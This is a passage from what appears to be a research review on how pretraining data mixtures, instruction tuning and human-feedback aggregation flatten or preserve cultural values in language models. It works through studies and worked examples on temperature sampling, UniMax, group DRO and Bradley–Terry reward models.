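The best evidence for the base model is that its mix of answers in each country was closer to the real mix than any other model's. Its answers would have to move by an average of 0.52 points to match the real distribution, compared with 0.71 points after instruction tuning. But shuffling the answers among a country's respondents would not change this distance, so a model can get the overall mix roughly right without predicting which people hold which views.

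Another of Ziaei's experiments shows how easily errors can increase spread. Ziaei replaced 5% of the survey-trained model's answers with answers from Qwen 3.5 9B, which was right only 39% of the time. The overall spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's rose from 0.13 to 0.36. The mix of answers also moved slightly closer to the real one. Ziaei treats this as a partial recovery of lost diversity, but the extra variety may consist largely of mistakes.

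*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) also found noise in base models. The larger ones often spread their answers almost evenly across the options, regardless of how Americans had answered the question. The models tested were much older, ranging from GPT-2 to the first LLaMA.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people divide over questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 is no better than a uniform guess, and 100 is a perfect match. The best base model scored 15.9, while the best post-trained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Instruction tuning improved predictions when people mostly agreed but worsened them when people were divided. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that tuning helps a model follow the request but also concentrates its probabilities on too few answers. They read the base models' probabilities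 directly but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so the two kinds of model weren't tested in quite the same way.

Factual questions offer another check, because variety in their answers has less to do with culture. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Ten answers from the base model fell into 9.26 groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the post-trained model. The paper describes the base model's answers as meaningful rather than random. But a program grouped the answers by shared pairs of words, so it could count two phrasings of the same answer as different. Much of the variety that post-training removes may therefore be in wording.

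If much of the base model's spread is noise, instruction tuning may not have erased anything about Nigeria. Suppose the base model has learned how age and religion shape Australians' opinions but has learned little about how Nigerians differ from one another. Its simulated Australians would vary partly because of their age and religion, while its simulated Nigerians would vary mostly because irrelevant details tipped the model between answers it gave almost equal probability. Both groups would look diverse until instruction tuning made the model more consistent, and then only the Australians would keep much of their spread. The gap would therefore come from pretraining, and instruction tuning would only expose it. Researchers could test this by checking whether the base model predicts differences among individual Australians better than differences among individual Nigerians.

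### Convergence that tuning brings out

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, offer more direct evidence that a base model can contain preferences that only become obvious later in training. They first gave 100 open-ended requests to Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 checkpoints and compared 50 responses to each request. The responses were already very similar after instruction tuning, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so. This matches Ziaei's finding about when the change appears.

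To find out whether instruction tuning had created the similarity, researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 examples of metaphors, none of them about the five topics to be tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For most of these topics, the trained model still used one image especially often. Nearly half of its metaphors for time, for example, compared time to a river.

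They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of responses, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. One example never made comparisons to food, such as time as a sandwich, common in the responses.

The base model showed similar preferences when the prompt resembled a chatbot's reply. Its images for time varied widely when the prompt simply asked it to complete a metaphor, but it chose a river in 87% of cases when the text started with "Sure! Happy to help." Under the same chatbot-style prompt, the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases, respectively.

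Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it. That last claim is too strong given their own results, in which the model learned the sandwich comparison after seeing it five to seven times. Real instruction collections can repeat an attitude far more often than that.

The same process could affect values. A base model might complete a Kenyan's diary with Kenyan norms but, when the text looks like an assistant's reply, follow the norms of the people who write most online advice. Instruction tuning would then make the second set of norms permanent. Nobody has tested this. The experiments covered only metaphors, and no population's answers are available as a baseline for how much those should vary.

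### Where instruction tuning gets its opinions

The checkpoints suggest that flattening happens in the stage before preference tuning, even though preference tuning can favour the majority of the people who rate responses. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models' stances change during post-training, also points to that earlier stage. The researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was supportive, opposed or neutral.

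The instruction examples largely determined the models' stances, though the examples' creators had not meant to teach any. Training on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a collection of synthetic tasks, instead raised its share of supportive responses by 15 points. The examples related to the test topics leaned the same way, with 72% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

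Preference tuning on two standard datasets usually changed these stances much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The preferred and rejected replies in those datasets differed mostly in style, so they provided little signal for changing the models' stances. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of replies that took opposite sides, some methods did shift the stances. The effect was strongest for pairs that pushed in the direction the model already leaned and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

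Instruction tuning can therefore give every user the opinions found in a small collection of examples. WildChat's examples were largely the cautious replies of one earlier chatbot. The study shows how a model's default opinions form, but it didn't test whether the models could still express other views when a prompt named a country.

The direction of the change also depends on the model, so post-training doesn't push every model towards the individualism common in Western societies. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as whether to wait for the host at an Indian dinner or eat while the food is hot. After post-training, Llama and Qwen chose the preference more often than their base versions did, while Mistral and DeepSeek chose the custom more often.

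### How much culture each stage's data contains

If instruction examples shape a model's defaults, it matters how many of them involve culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues used a language model to tag cultural content, including facts about customs, social norms, preferences and biases, in public datasets from each training stage. The table shows the share of examples with such content, overall and in selected subjects.

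| | Pretraining (CulturaX) | Instruction tuning (Dolci) | Preference tuning (UltraFeedback) | Reasoning (OpenThoughts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 65% | 12% | 18% | 0.8% |
| Humanities and arts | 88% | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| Social sciences | 87% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| General | 74% | 28% | 30% | 8% |
| Mathematics | 18% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics as a share of the dataset | 0.1% | 42% | 4% | 89% |

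The cultural share of the data doesn't fall at every stage of training. Sahu and colleagues write that preference data has a smaller cultural share than instruction data, but their totals show a larger one, 18% compared with 12%. The difference comes mainly from mathematics, which makes up much of the instruction data and little of the preference data. If both had the same mix of subjects as the pretraining sample, about 26% of the instruction data and 23% of the preference data would be cultural.

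The same calculation shows that mathematics and coding aren't the main reason for the fall after pretraining. Changing the mix of subjects raises the instruction figure only from 12% to 26%, so most of the gap to 65% remains. Even among humanities examples, a smaller share has cultural content after pretraining.

Part of that remaining difference may come from the method. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole pretraining documents but only the users' prompts in the later data, so the tagger had less text in which to find cultural content in the later data. They assumed that if a prompt contained culture, a suitable reply would too. But a prompt about a quarrel with one's father might mention no culture while the reply takes a position on obedience, so these figures could leave out values that the examples teach.

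The tags are also uncertain because people often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement between three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha for the culture tags ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between the model and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. A 6-point difference between two datasets is therefore weak evidence, but random disagreement is unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to under 1%.

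The comparison also mixes datasets from different developers, so it doesn't track one model's data from one training stage to the next. Because the pretraining sample gave most languages equal numbers of documents, its 65% may differ from the share in a typical model's pretraining data.

Data for later stages can include more cultural content if developers look for it. Cultural content made up 68% of the Aya dataset, for which volunteers from many countries wrote instructions, and 50% of PRISM, a preference dataset with an international group of participants. In a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, 24% of the samples had cultural content, twice the share in the instruction data.

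Adding languages had a different effect. When Sahu and colleagues added each dataset's languages one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, the share of cultural content soon levelled off, while the number of places mentioned kept rising. Translation may not even add places, since a maths problem about a shop in Ohio is still about Ohio after it is translated into Hindi.

Sahu and colleagues also tested two ways of using their tags, both on versions of Tiny Aya. First, they trained the finished model further on only the cultural examples, about 15% of a multilingual instruction collection. Its accuracy at judging what is socially acceptable in different countries rose by just 0.2 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5.

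In the second test, Sahu and colleagues trained the base model on the whole collection with tags added to the examples. Compared with training on the same examples without tags, this raised accuracy on social norms from 65.4% to 73.4% and on a test of social bias from 41.3% to 47.3%, but lowered accuracy on everyday cultural facts by 1 point. They explain that the method makes cultural content more explicit without adding any. But the tags also recorded each example's subject, task, language and location, so the culture tags alone may not explain the gains. The result resembles the gains in *MAPLE* from labelling news with its origin, and it suggests that models can make better use of the cultural text already in their training data.

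None of these figures shows that a model loses the cultural knowledge it gained in pretraining. A developer could train a model only on algebra after pretraining and leave its knowledge of Nigerian weddings mostly intact. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge later training overwrites.

### When the training data is the survey itself

A developer might try to offset the shortage by training on people's survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, researchers did this with six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, using World Values Survey data from 14 countries. They trained on the answers of 20 people per country, then asked the models to answer as 80 people per country, each described by details such as sex, age, education and social class.

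The researchers scored diversity as well as alignment. Diversity is the average difference between the model's answers for people from different countries. The researchers multiplied both scores by 100 and gave partial credit for nearby answers on ordered scales.

Training raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. It also lowered diversity in every model, whether or not the training data included the United States and Australia:

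| Model | Diversity before | After training on all 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | | |

All six models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the "before" column doesn't describe base models.

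The human figure of 37.9 includes disagreement between individuals as well as differences between countries. If two countries are each split evenly on a yes-or-no question, their distributions of opinion are identical, but a random person from one would disagree with a random person from the other half the time, for a score of 50. If 60% of one country and 80% of the other answer yes, two random people, one from each country, would disagree 44% of the time. A model that represented both percentages exactly but always gave the most likely answer would answer yes for everyone and score 0.

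The models in this study always gave their most likely answer, so a low score doesn't mean they had merged the countries internally. Still, a score of 0.5 means nearly every simulated person gave the same answer to a given question, so a user would see almost no difference between the countries.

The models' shared answer was often the most common answer among people, but not always. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models gave "not very much" as everyone's answer. On this question, training produced neither a mixture of people's answers nor the majority's answer.

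After training on all 14 countries, alignment with the Nigerian group that the models matched worst rose in three models and fell in three, although the researchers describe a decline across all the model families. It fell sharply in Qwen 2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. When the researchers left the United States and Australia out of the training data, alignment fell in all six models. One would expect the opposite if Western examples were crowding out Nigerian ones, but this version also had 15% less training data.

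The paper suggests that cultural differences shrink because fine-tuning has a "low-rank" bias, meaning it can change a model's activations in only a few independent directions. Those directions would go to the patterns that reduce the loss most, and finer cultural distinctions would be lost. As evidence, the researchers compared the neurons that responded most strongly to the survey questions before and after training. In most cases, under 10% of the neurons that were most active before training were still among the most active afterward.

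That shows that training reorganised the models' activity, but not that a shortage of directions caused the flattening, and the researchers say their analysis doesn't establish a cause. A simpler possible explanation is that, with answers from only 20 people per country, a model can most easily learn which answer is popular overall, and always choosing the most likely answer then hides whatever else it learned. Comparing the models' full probabilities for each country would help distinguish between these explanations.

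### Preference tuning and supervised tuning compared

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each country, so examples from different countries could not compete. They used a joint dataset of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Language models turned each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that did not. The researchers then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

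GPT-5 Mini scored the models' replies to 900 other dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power. The average distance from the target country's scores was between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India) smaller than the original model's. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged the new replies more typical of their country's values 66% of the time, though Brazil's result on its own was not statistically significant.

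The five models still differed from one another much less than the five countries did. The average distance between two countries was 0.494 on the seven-point scales, and the average distance between their models was 0.089, or 18% as much. Ordinary supervised tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the preferred replies and ignores the rejected ones, produced models that differed 23% as much as the countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

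All five models began as the same model, so training created the differences between them, though far fewer than it should have. Agarwal and colleagues instead describe this as post-training compressing diversity. The gain from a second pass suggests that the training was incomplete. It also means that only the one-pass figures, 18% and 23%, give a fair comparison of the two methods. Larger differences aren't necessarily more accurate, since two models can move apart without moving closer to their countries' values.

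The training examples retained most of the differences between countries found in the original survey answers. A simple classifier could identify which of the five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the generated replies, compared with 89% using the original answers and 20% by guessing.

The models' answers on gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the original model's safety training may conflict with answers that accept unequal treatment of men and women. If so, developers intended part of the flattening, and a method that restored every cultural difference would undo that part.

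## How to weight cultures in the training text

Post-training can only bring out norms that the base model has learned, which depend partly on the mixture weights. If developers don't adjust the weights, the cultures that publish the most supply most of the training text. Researchers have invented several rules to correct this, but they designed them for languages and tested them on language skill, so the rules' effect on values mostly has to be inferred.

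### Raising the weight of small sources

The usual correction is temperature sampling, which gives small languages more than their natural share of the training examples. If a language's natural share is *p*ᵢ, its mixture weight becomes

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and as *T* rises the weights approach equality. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, list temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33 for earlier multilingual models. With three sources and *T* = 3.3, the weights would change as follows.

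| Natural share | Weight at *T* = 3.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 0.6 times |
| 9% | 28% | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 15% | 15 times |

If the total amount of training stays the same, the model trains on each text from the smallest source about 15 times as often as before.

In the two-culture example, this temperature would raise B's weight from 10% to 34%. The best answer to a question without a cue would move from 26% yes to 40%. With a clear cue for B, the best answer would still be 80%, because repeating B's text doesn't change what B's writers think. But learning that answer would reduce the model's average loss by more. If B supplied only 1% of the text, temperature sampling would raise its weight to 20%, and the average reduction in loss from using B's name would grow from 0.012 bits per question to 0.18. That might raise some of B's norms above the threshold below which a model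 learns nothing.

The harm to the majority seems small. Foroutan and colleagues repeated their experiment on 25 to 400 languages with temperature sampling. The loss on English rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400, whereas it had stayed flat under the natural distribution. English benchmark scores fell by about one point, which is within the margin of error.

Every run had the same amount of English, so a shortage of English text can't explain the rise. Foroutan and colleagues call it a "curse of data quality", because temperature sampling trains the model more on the smallest languages, whose text is often noisy. For example, Chung and colleagues cite an audit of mC4, a large collection of web text, in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi and half were in other languages. But Foroutan and colleagues didn't test their explanation by cleaning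 the text. Temperature sampling also reduced training on languages such as German and French, which probably help a model learn English.

### Limiting repetition

Temperature sampling gives a small language more weight by repeating its text. Chung and colleagues calculate that, at *T* = 3.33 and a trillion tokens of training, a model would go through the text in mC4's smallest languages more than 100 times. In their shorter experiments, a model with 1.2 billion parameters showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, the smallest language. One with 3.7 billion showed a little, and one with 13 billion showed a lot. Competition for capacity affects larger models less, but they also memorise repeated text more easily. A model that has memorised a small culture's few documents may reproduce the opinions of the people who happened to write them instead of learning what is common in the culture.

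UniMax limits the number of passes through any language's text to *N*. It works from the smallest language to the largest, each time dividing the remaining training budget equally among the languages left. If a language's share would take more than *N* passes, it gets *N* passes and the larger languages divide the rest. Suppose three languages have 90, 9 and 1 billion tokens, the budget is 100 billion and *N* is 4. The smallest language gets 4 billion tokens, the middle one 36 billion and the largest 60 billion. Temperature sampling would have given the smallest 15 billion, or 15 passes.

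The rule mainly helps languages of middling size. Chung and colleagues give these weights for an updated version of mC4, with a training run of about a trillion tokens and a limit of one pass:

| Language | Text available (billions of characters) | Natural share | Temperature sampling (*T* = 3.33) | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,396 | 46.58% | 5.75% | 3.22% |
| Chinese | 556 | 1.93% | 2.21% | 3.22% |
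| Hindi | 75 | 0.26% | 1.21% | 1.60% |
| Swahili | 4.1 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.09% |
| Yoruba | 0.3 | under 0.01% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

UniMax gives Chinese and Hindi more weight than either of the other two rules does. It gives Swahili and Yoruba far less weight than temperature sampling does, because they have so little text that a single pass through it is short.

UniMax still did slightly better on average in tests of question answering in nine languages. Models with 13 billion parameters scored 84.4 with UniMax, 84.0 with temperature sampling and 82.2 with natural shares. Moving from natural shares to UniMax raised the Bengali score from 83.8 to 89.5 and lowered the English score only from 79.1 to 78.1, even though English dropped from 48% of the training to about 1%. Apparently, a model can lose little skill in a majority language even when most of that language's weight is removed, partly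 because text in other languages helps. The model might lose more of the majority's values after such a cut, because other societies' text is a poor source for them.

### Training for the worst-served group

A different approach changes the weights during training, according to how well the model is doing on each group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

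min over θ of [max over groups *g* of *L*_g(θ)],

where *L*_g is the average loss on group *g*. As *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, explains, training alternates between raising the weights of groups with high loss and updating the model on the reweighted examples. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, had earlier used a related method with topics as the groups. Their model, trained on news and Yelp reviews but tested only on reviews, had a perplexity 5.5 points lower than one trained in the ordinary way.

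Under group DRO, a group's size no longer determines its influence. In the two-culture example, the best answer without a cue becomes 50% yes, however little B writes, because any other answer would raise the loss for one of the cultures.

A high loss doesn't always mean that a model serves a group badly, because some languages and societies are harder to predict than others. Suppose B's writers were split evenly instead of 80 to 20. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1 bit on B's question, compared with 0.72 on A's, because nobody can predict which side of an even split a writer will take. Group DRO would keep adding weight to B, even though the model has nothing left to learn there. On a question without a cue, the model would again settle on 50%, which matches B exactly, regardless of A's split. B would therefore have more influence over the default answer because its writers are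 more divided.

A developer could instead compare each group's loss with the loss of a model trained on that group alone. This works badly for the smallest groups, whose own models would have too little text to perform well and so would set too low a standard. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes a less extreme version that averages the losses of several of the worst-performing groups, so that one unusually difficult group has less influence on training. Neither change supplies missing text, and Hershcovich and colleagues cite a study in which group DRO brought no benefit for Creole languages, which have very little text.

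### Searching for the best mixture

Recent work tries to calculate the best weights instead of relying on a fixed rule. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, treat languages as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is a lower loss. A language's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it lowers the loss on a target language, taken over every possible set of other languages. After rescaling these values so that the most helpful language scores 1, the researchers calculate the total support for target language *j* as

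Θⱼ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢφᵢⱼ,

where *p*ᵢ is the weight of language *i* and φᵢⱼ is its rescaled value to *j*. The predicted loss falls as Θⱼ rises. The researchers then search for the weights that minimise the total loss over all the languages.

They did this for ten languages and confirmed the result by training models with 243 million parameters. The best weights depended heavily on the goal. The table shows the results for seven of the languages under three goals: the lowest total loss, the lowest total after dividing each loss by a single-language model's loss, and the best average over five languages on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage.

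| Language | Lowest total loss | Lowest total of adjusted losses | Best HellaSwag average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.0% | 18.1% | 95.7% |
| German | 13.5% | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| French | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Croatian | 6.8% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Finnish | 5.3% | 10.3% | not included |
| Malay | 1.5% | 2.6% | not included |

Adjusting for difficulty nearly doubled Finnish's share. The supposedly ideal mixture for five languages contained almost no German, French or Spanish, and its average accuracy was 35.6%, only 1.3 percentage points higher than with equal weights.

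Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*. For each language, they estimate how much text in that language alone would give the same loss as the mixture, and choose weights that make this effective amount as large as possible while keeping a balance between languages. They tested the method on 16 languages. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it beat equal and natural weights on 13 of 14 benchmarks. Equal weights did better on the other benchmark, a Chinese exam.

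Neither study measures values, and using their methods to weight cultures could be harmful. Both choose weights partly by how much text in one language helps with another. French and Spanish probably received so little weight in Cao and colleagues' mixtures because the model had already learned much of what it needed from English and German text. That makes sense for grammar and general knowledge, but English text can't replace French text as a source for what French people think about religion in schools. A mixture chosen this way could cut a culture's text because related languages help with its language, even if its norms are very different. Guo and colleagues' method instead gave larger shares to the languages that benefited most from the others, but it measured that benefit by loss, which can fail to show changes in norms.

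### Who or what should count equally

Both methods also need importance weights, which set how much each language's loss counts. Cao and colleagues suggest basing them on how much text people produce in each language, while Guo and colleagues suggest choosing them to suit the application. The calculation can find the best mixture for those priorities, but it can't determine whether they are fair.

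Suppose that A, which writes 90% of the text, has 40 million people in three countries, and B has 60 million people in one. Each culture has its own language. The default answer depends on what the developer counts equally:

| Unit that counts equally | B's mixture weight | "Yes" without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Token of text | 10% | 26% |
| Country | 25% | 35% |
| Culture or language | 50% | 50% |
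| Person | 60% | 56% |

Each rule involves a moral choice. Counting tokens equally gives more influence to people who publish more, and therefore to societies with more money, schooling and internet access. Counting people equally follows one person, one vote, and leaves a people of 50,000 with almost no weight. Counting countries equally gives Iceland as much weight as India, and gives none to nations without a state. Counting languages equally protects small languages, but treats the many societies that write in English or Spanish as one.

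Current practice is far from counting people equally. Chung and colleagues compared each language's share of the training text for mT5 with its native speakers' share of the world's population. Some languages had a seventh of the weight that their number of speakers would justify, and others had more than 900 times as much. The five most under-represented were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, while European languages tended to have more than their share. Odia, which has 33 million native speakers in India, was missing. Weighting languages equally would not fix this, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge when they question whether language is the right unit.

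Communities, such as religious or ethnic groups, may come closest to what people mean by a culture, but someone has to decide which ones to count. Hershcovich and colleagues describe a range from treating each individual separately, which threatens privacy, to treating all Spanish speakers as one group. They also warn that a community may have its own wishes about what technology should do with its language. It might prefer to keep sacred or private material out of training, even if that lowers its weight. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) point out in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* that most measures of fairness rest on Western ideas of distributive justice, so even aiming for a fair share may not reflect what every culture wants.

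The weights also affect how a model responds to weak cues. In the earlier example of an expression typical of B, the best prediction was 44% yes with natural weights. With equal weights, 86% of the texts containing the expression would come from B, and the best prediction would be 71% yes. That is an improvement if half the model's users come from each culture. If nine in ten come from A, the model would give B's usual answer to many people from A who use the expression.

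### Balance within a language

Weighting text by language leaves the proportions of cultures within each language unchanged. Sahu and colleagues examined Spanish documents and found eight times as many about Spain as about Chile. Tripling the weight of Spanish would not change that ratio. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore call such corrections "culture-agnostic" and suggest applying the same methods to cultures directly. That requires a culture label for each text, such as the culture tags that Sahu and colleagues used, and any errors in the labels would carry over into the weighting.

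Developers also change the balance when they filter the text, before they set any weights, and increasing a weight later can't restore the documents they removed. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a study of C4, an English web collection, which found that a filter for slurs and obscene words disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including African American and LGBTQ+ people.

Filters also affect languages unequally. To reduce mislabelled text, Chung and colleagues kept only documents whose language a program had identified with at least 95% confidence. This removed 6% of mC4's documents overall, but 86% of those labelled Welsh and 85% of those labelled Sindhi. Some of the removed text was presumably real Welsh and Sindhi. They also found that some terms on mC4's lists of offensive terms appear inside harmless Chinese words. When they dropped the terms that had removed more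 than a tenth of a language's documents, the amount of Chinese text more than doubled, a larger change than many weighting rules would make.

Raising one culture's weight may also affect answers about others. Li and colleagues found that the more often a culture appeared in the training text, the more its typical food and clothing tended to turn up in answers about other cultures (rank correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). A developer who greatly increased the amount of Korean text might therefore find more Korean dishes in answers about Korea's neighbours. These are correlations from one model, so they don't show that changing the weights would have this effect.

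### Share and quantity

A mixture weight is a share, and the same share can mean very different amounts of text. The number of times a model reads a culture's text is

(mixture weight × total training tokens) / (tokens available from that culture).

If a culture has 1 billion tokens of text and a weight of 1%, training on 100 billion tokens uses that text once, while training on 10 trillion tokens uses it 100 times. A weight that works in a small trial can therefore cause heavy repetition in the final model. Guo and colleagues also found that with small training budgets, the best weights gave larger shares to simpler languages and those with less text. As budgets grew, the best weights shifted towards more complex languages, which continued to benefit from extra text.

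It isn't clear whether a small culture needs a larger share of the training text or just more text. Foroutan and colleagues found that adding English did not harm languages that kept all their text, so they advise developers to collect and clean more text in small languages instead of cutting back on English. But Gu and colleagues found that a low share could stop a model from learning facts even after it had trained on them thousands of times.

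The results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Grammar and common words appear in nearly every sentence, so a language can keep a low average loss even when its share of the training text falls. A specific fact appears rarely, so a smaller share can push it below the threshold. The same could happen to a culture's more obscure norms, such as one region's funeral etiquette. A model trained with more English text could therefore still learn Swahili well but miss some of what Swahili speakers wrote about their customs.

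### Fewer texts or shorter ones

When a developer can't raise a source's share of the training text, Gu and colleagues propose two ways to make each fact in that source appear more often.

One method is to train on a random part of the source and repeat it more often. In theory, the share of the training text needed to learn a set of facts is proportional to the number of facts, so halving the set halves the share. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing from 1.28 million invented biographies even at a 30% share, which already harmed its general performance too much. Keeping a random quarter of the biographies raised accuracy to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%, without unacceptable harm to general performance. At 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell to near zero.

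The other remedy is to add compact versions of facts to the original text, so that each fact takes fewer tokens. Gu and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, reducing each to a line with the person's name, birth date and occupation. The biographies and short lines together always made up 10% of the training text. When the short lines totaled 10% of the biographies' length, the model learned about four times as many facts as it did without them. At 30%, it learned about 20 times as many. Without short lines, training on a random half of the biographies also led the model to learn about four times as many facts as training on all of them.

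Both remedies could reduce the variety within a culture. If a thousand of B's documents discuss a question, a random quarter would still contain roughly 80% yes and 20% no. But if only three documents describe a village's custom, there is a 42% chance that the quarter would include none of them. Choosing the most popular or best-written documents instead of a random sample would probably lose more variety, since dissenters and small communities are less likely to have written them. Developers could limit this loss by sampling separately from each region and community, and by drawing a new sample for each stage of training, though every text would then appear less often again.

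Compact rewriting can distort even the common views. A birth date has one correct value, but "B accepts divorce" leaves out the fifth of B's writers who don't. Suppose a developer added enough of these short statements to double how often the model sees an answer to whether B accepts divorce. Half of the answers would then come from B's writers, 80% of whom say yes, and half from statements that always say yes. If the model treated both kinds of text alike, the probability of "yes" that best fits its training text would rise from 80% to 90%. If the statements made answers four times as frequent as they were originally, it would rise to 95%.

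Short statements that included the percentages, or four "yes" statements for every "no", would avoid this error. They would still leave out people's reasons, and Yao and colleagues found that people from different societies can give the same answer because of different values. A model trained mainly on such statements might correctly report that most people in B accept divorce, then defend that view with arguments learned from A.

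## How to weight cultures in human feedback

A culture can be well represented in the training text and still lose its influence when people judge a model's responses. Developers pay annotators to compare responses, then usually combine their choices into a single score for each response. How developers combine those choices determines whose preferences prevail when annotators from different cultures disagree.

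### From comparisons to one reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to give each response a score, *r*, and then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring response X to response Y is

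1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(X) − *r*(Y)])).

Only the gap between the scores matters. If 60% of annotators prefer X and 40% prefer Y, the gap that fits best is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

Developers also penalise the assistant for departing from the model they started with. Training looks for the assistant π that maximises

average reward − β × D(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the original model, β sets the size of the penalty, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the solution in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that treats feedback as a kind of voting. In terms of β, the ideal assistant multiplies each response's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A gap of 0.405 therefore multiplies the odds of X by 1.5 when β is 1, and by about 58 when β is 0.1.

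| Penalty (β) | Chance of X if the original model gave it 50% | Chance of X if the original model gave it 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

With equal starting odds and a penalty of 1, the assistant's answers are exactly as divided as the annotators'. With a penalty of 0.1, its answers are nearly unanimous even though the annotators are still split 60–40. The original model's leanings also matter, because a strong penalty preserves them even when most annotators disagree, as the last column shows.

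*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, designed to make the assistant's probabilities match the annotators' preferences. It would give X a 60% chance in both columns if the reward model had learned the split correctly. But according to Halpern and colleagues, developers often replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which makes a 60–40 split look the same as a 95–5 split.

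In the two-culture example, suppose 90% of annotators come from A and 10% from B, and each prefers the answer they would give themselves. If the prompt gives no cue about culture, 26% of all annotators prefer "yes". With a penalty of 0.1, an assistant that starts out equally likely to answer yes or no would end up answering yes about three times in 100,000. If the prompt names B, and the feedback includes enough such prompts, the reward model can learn that 80% of B's annotators prefer "yes". The assistant would then answer yes practically every time. With the cue, A's majority no longer determines the answer for B, but the assistant still almost never gives the answer that the other 20% of B's annotators prefer.

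### How pooling resembles a vote

Reward models usually get no information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". It proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on the pooled choices of people with different preferences ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely to appear, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

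With only two responses, the Borda count is the same as majority rule. With more, the result depends on which other responses are on the list. Suppose Z is a clumsy version of Y, and 60% of annotators rank X first, Y second and Z last, while the other 40% rank Y first, Z second and X last.

| Response | Share who prefer it to each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% over Y, 60% over Z | 60% |
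| Y | 40% over X, 100% over Z | 70% |
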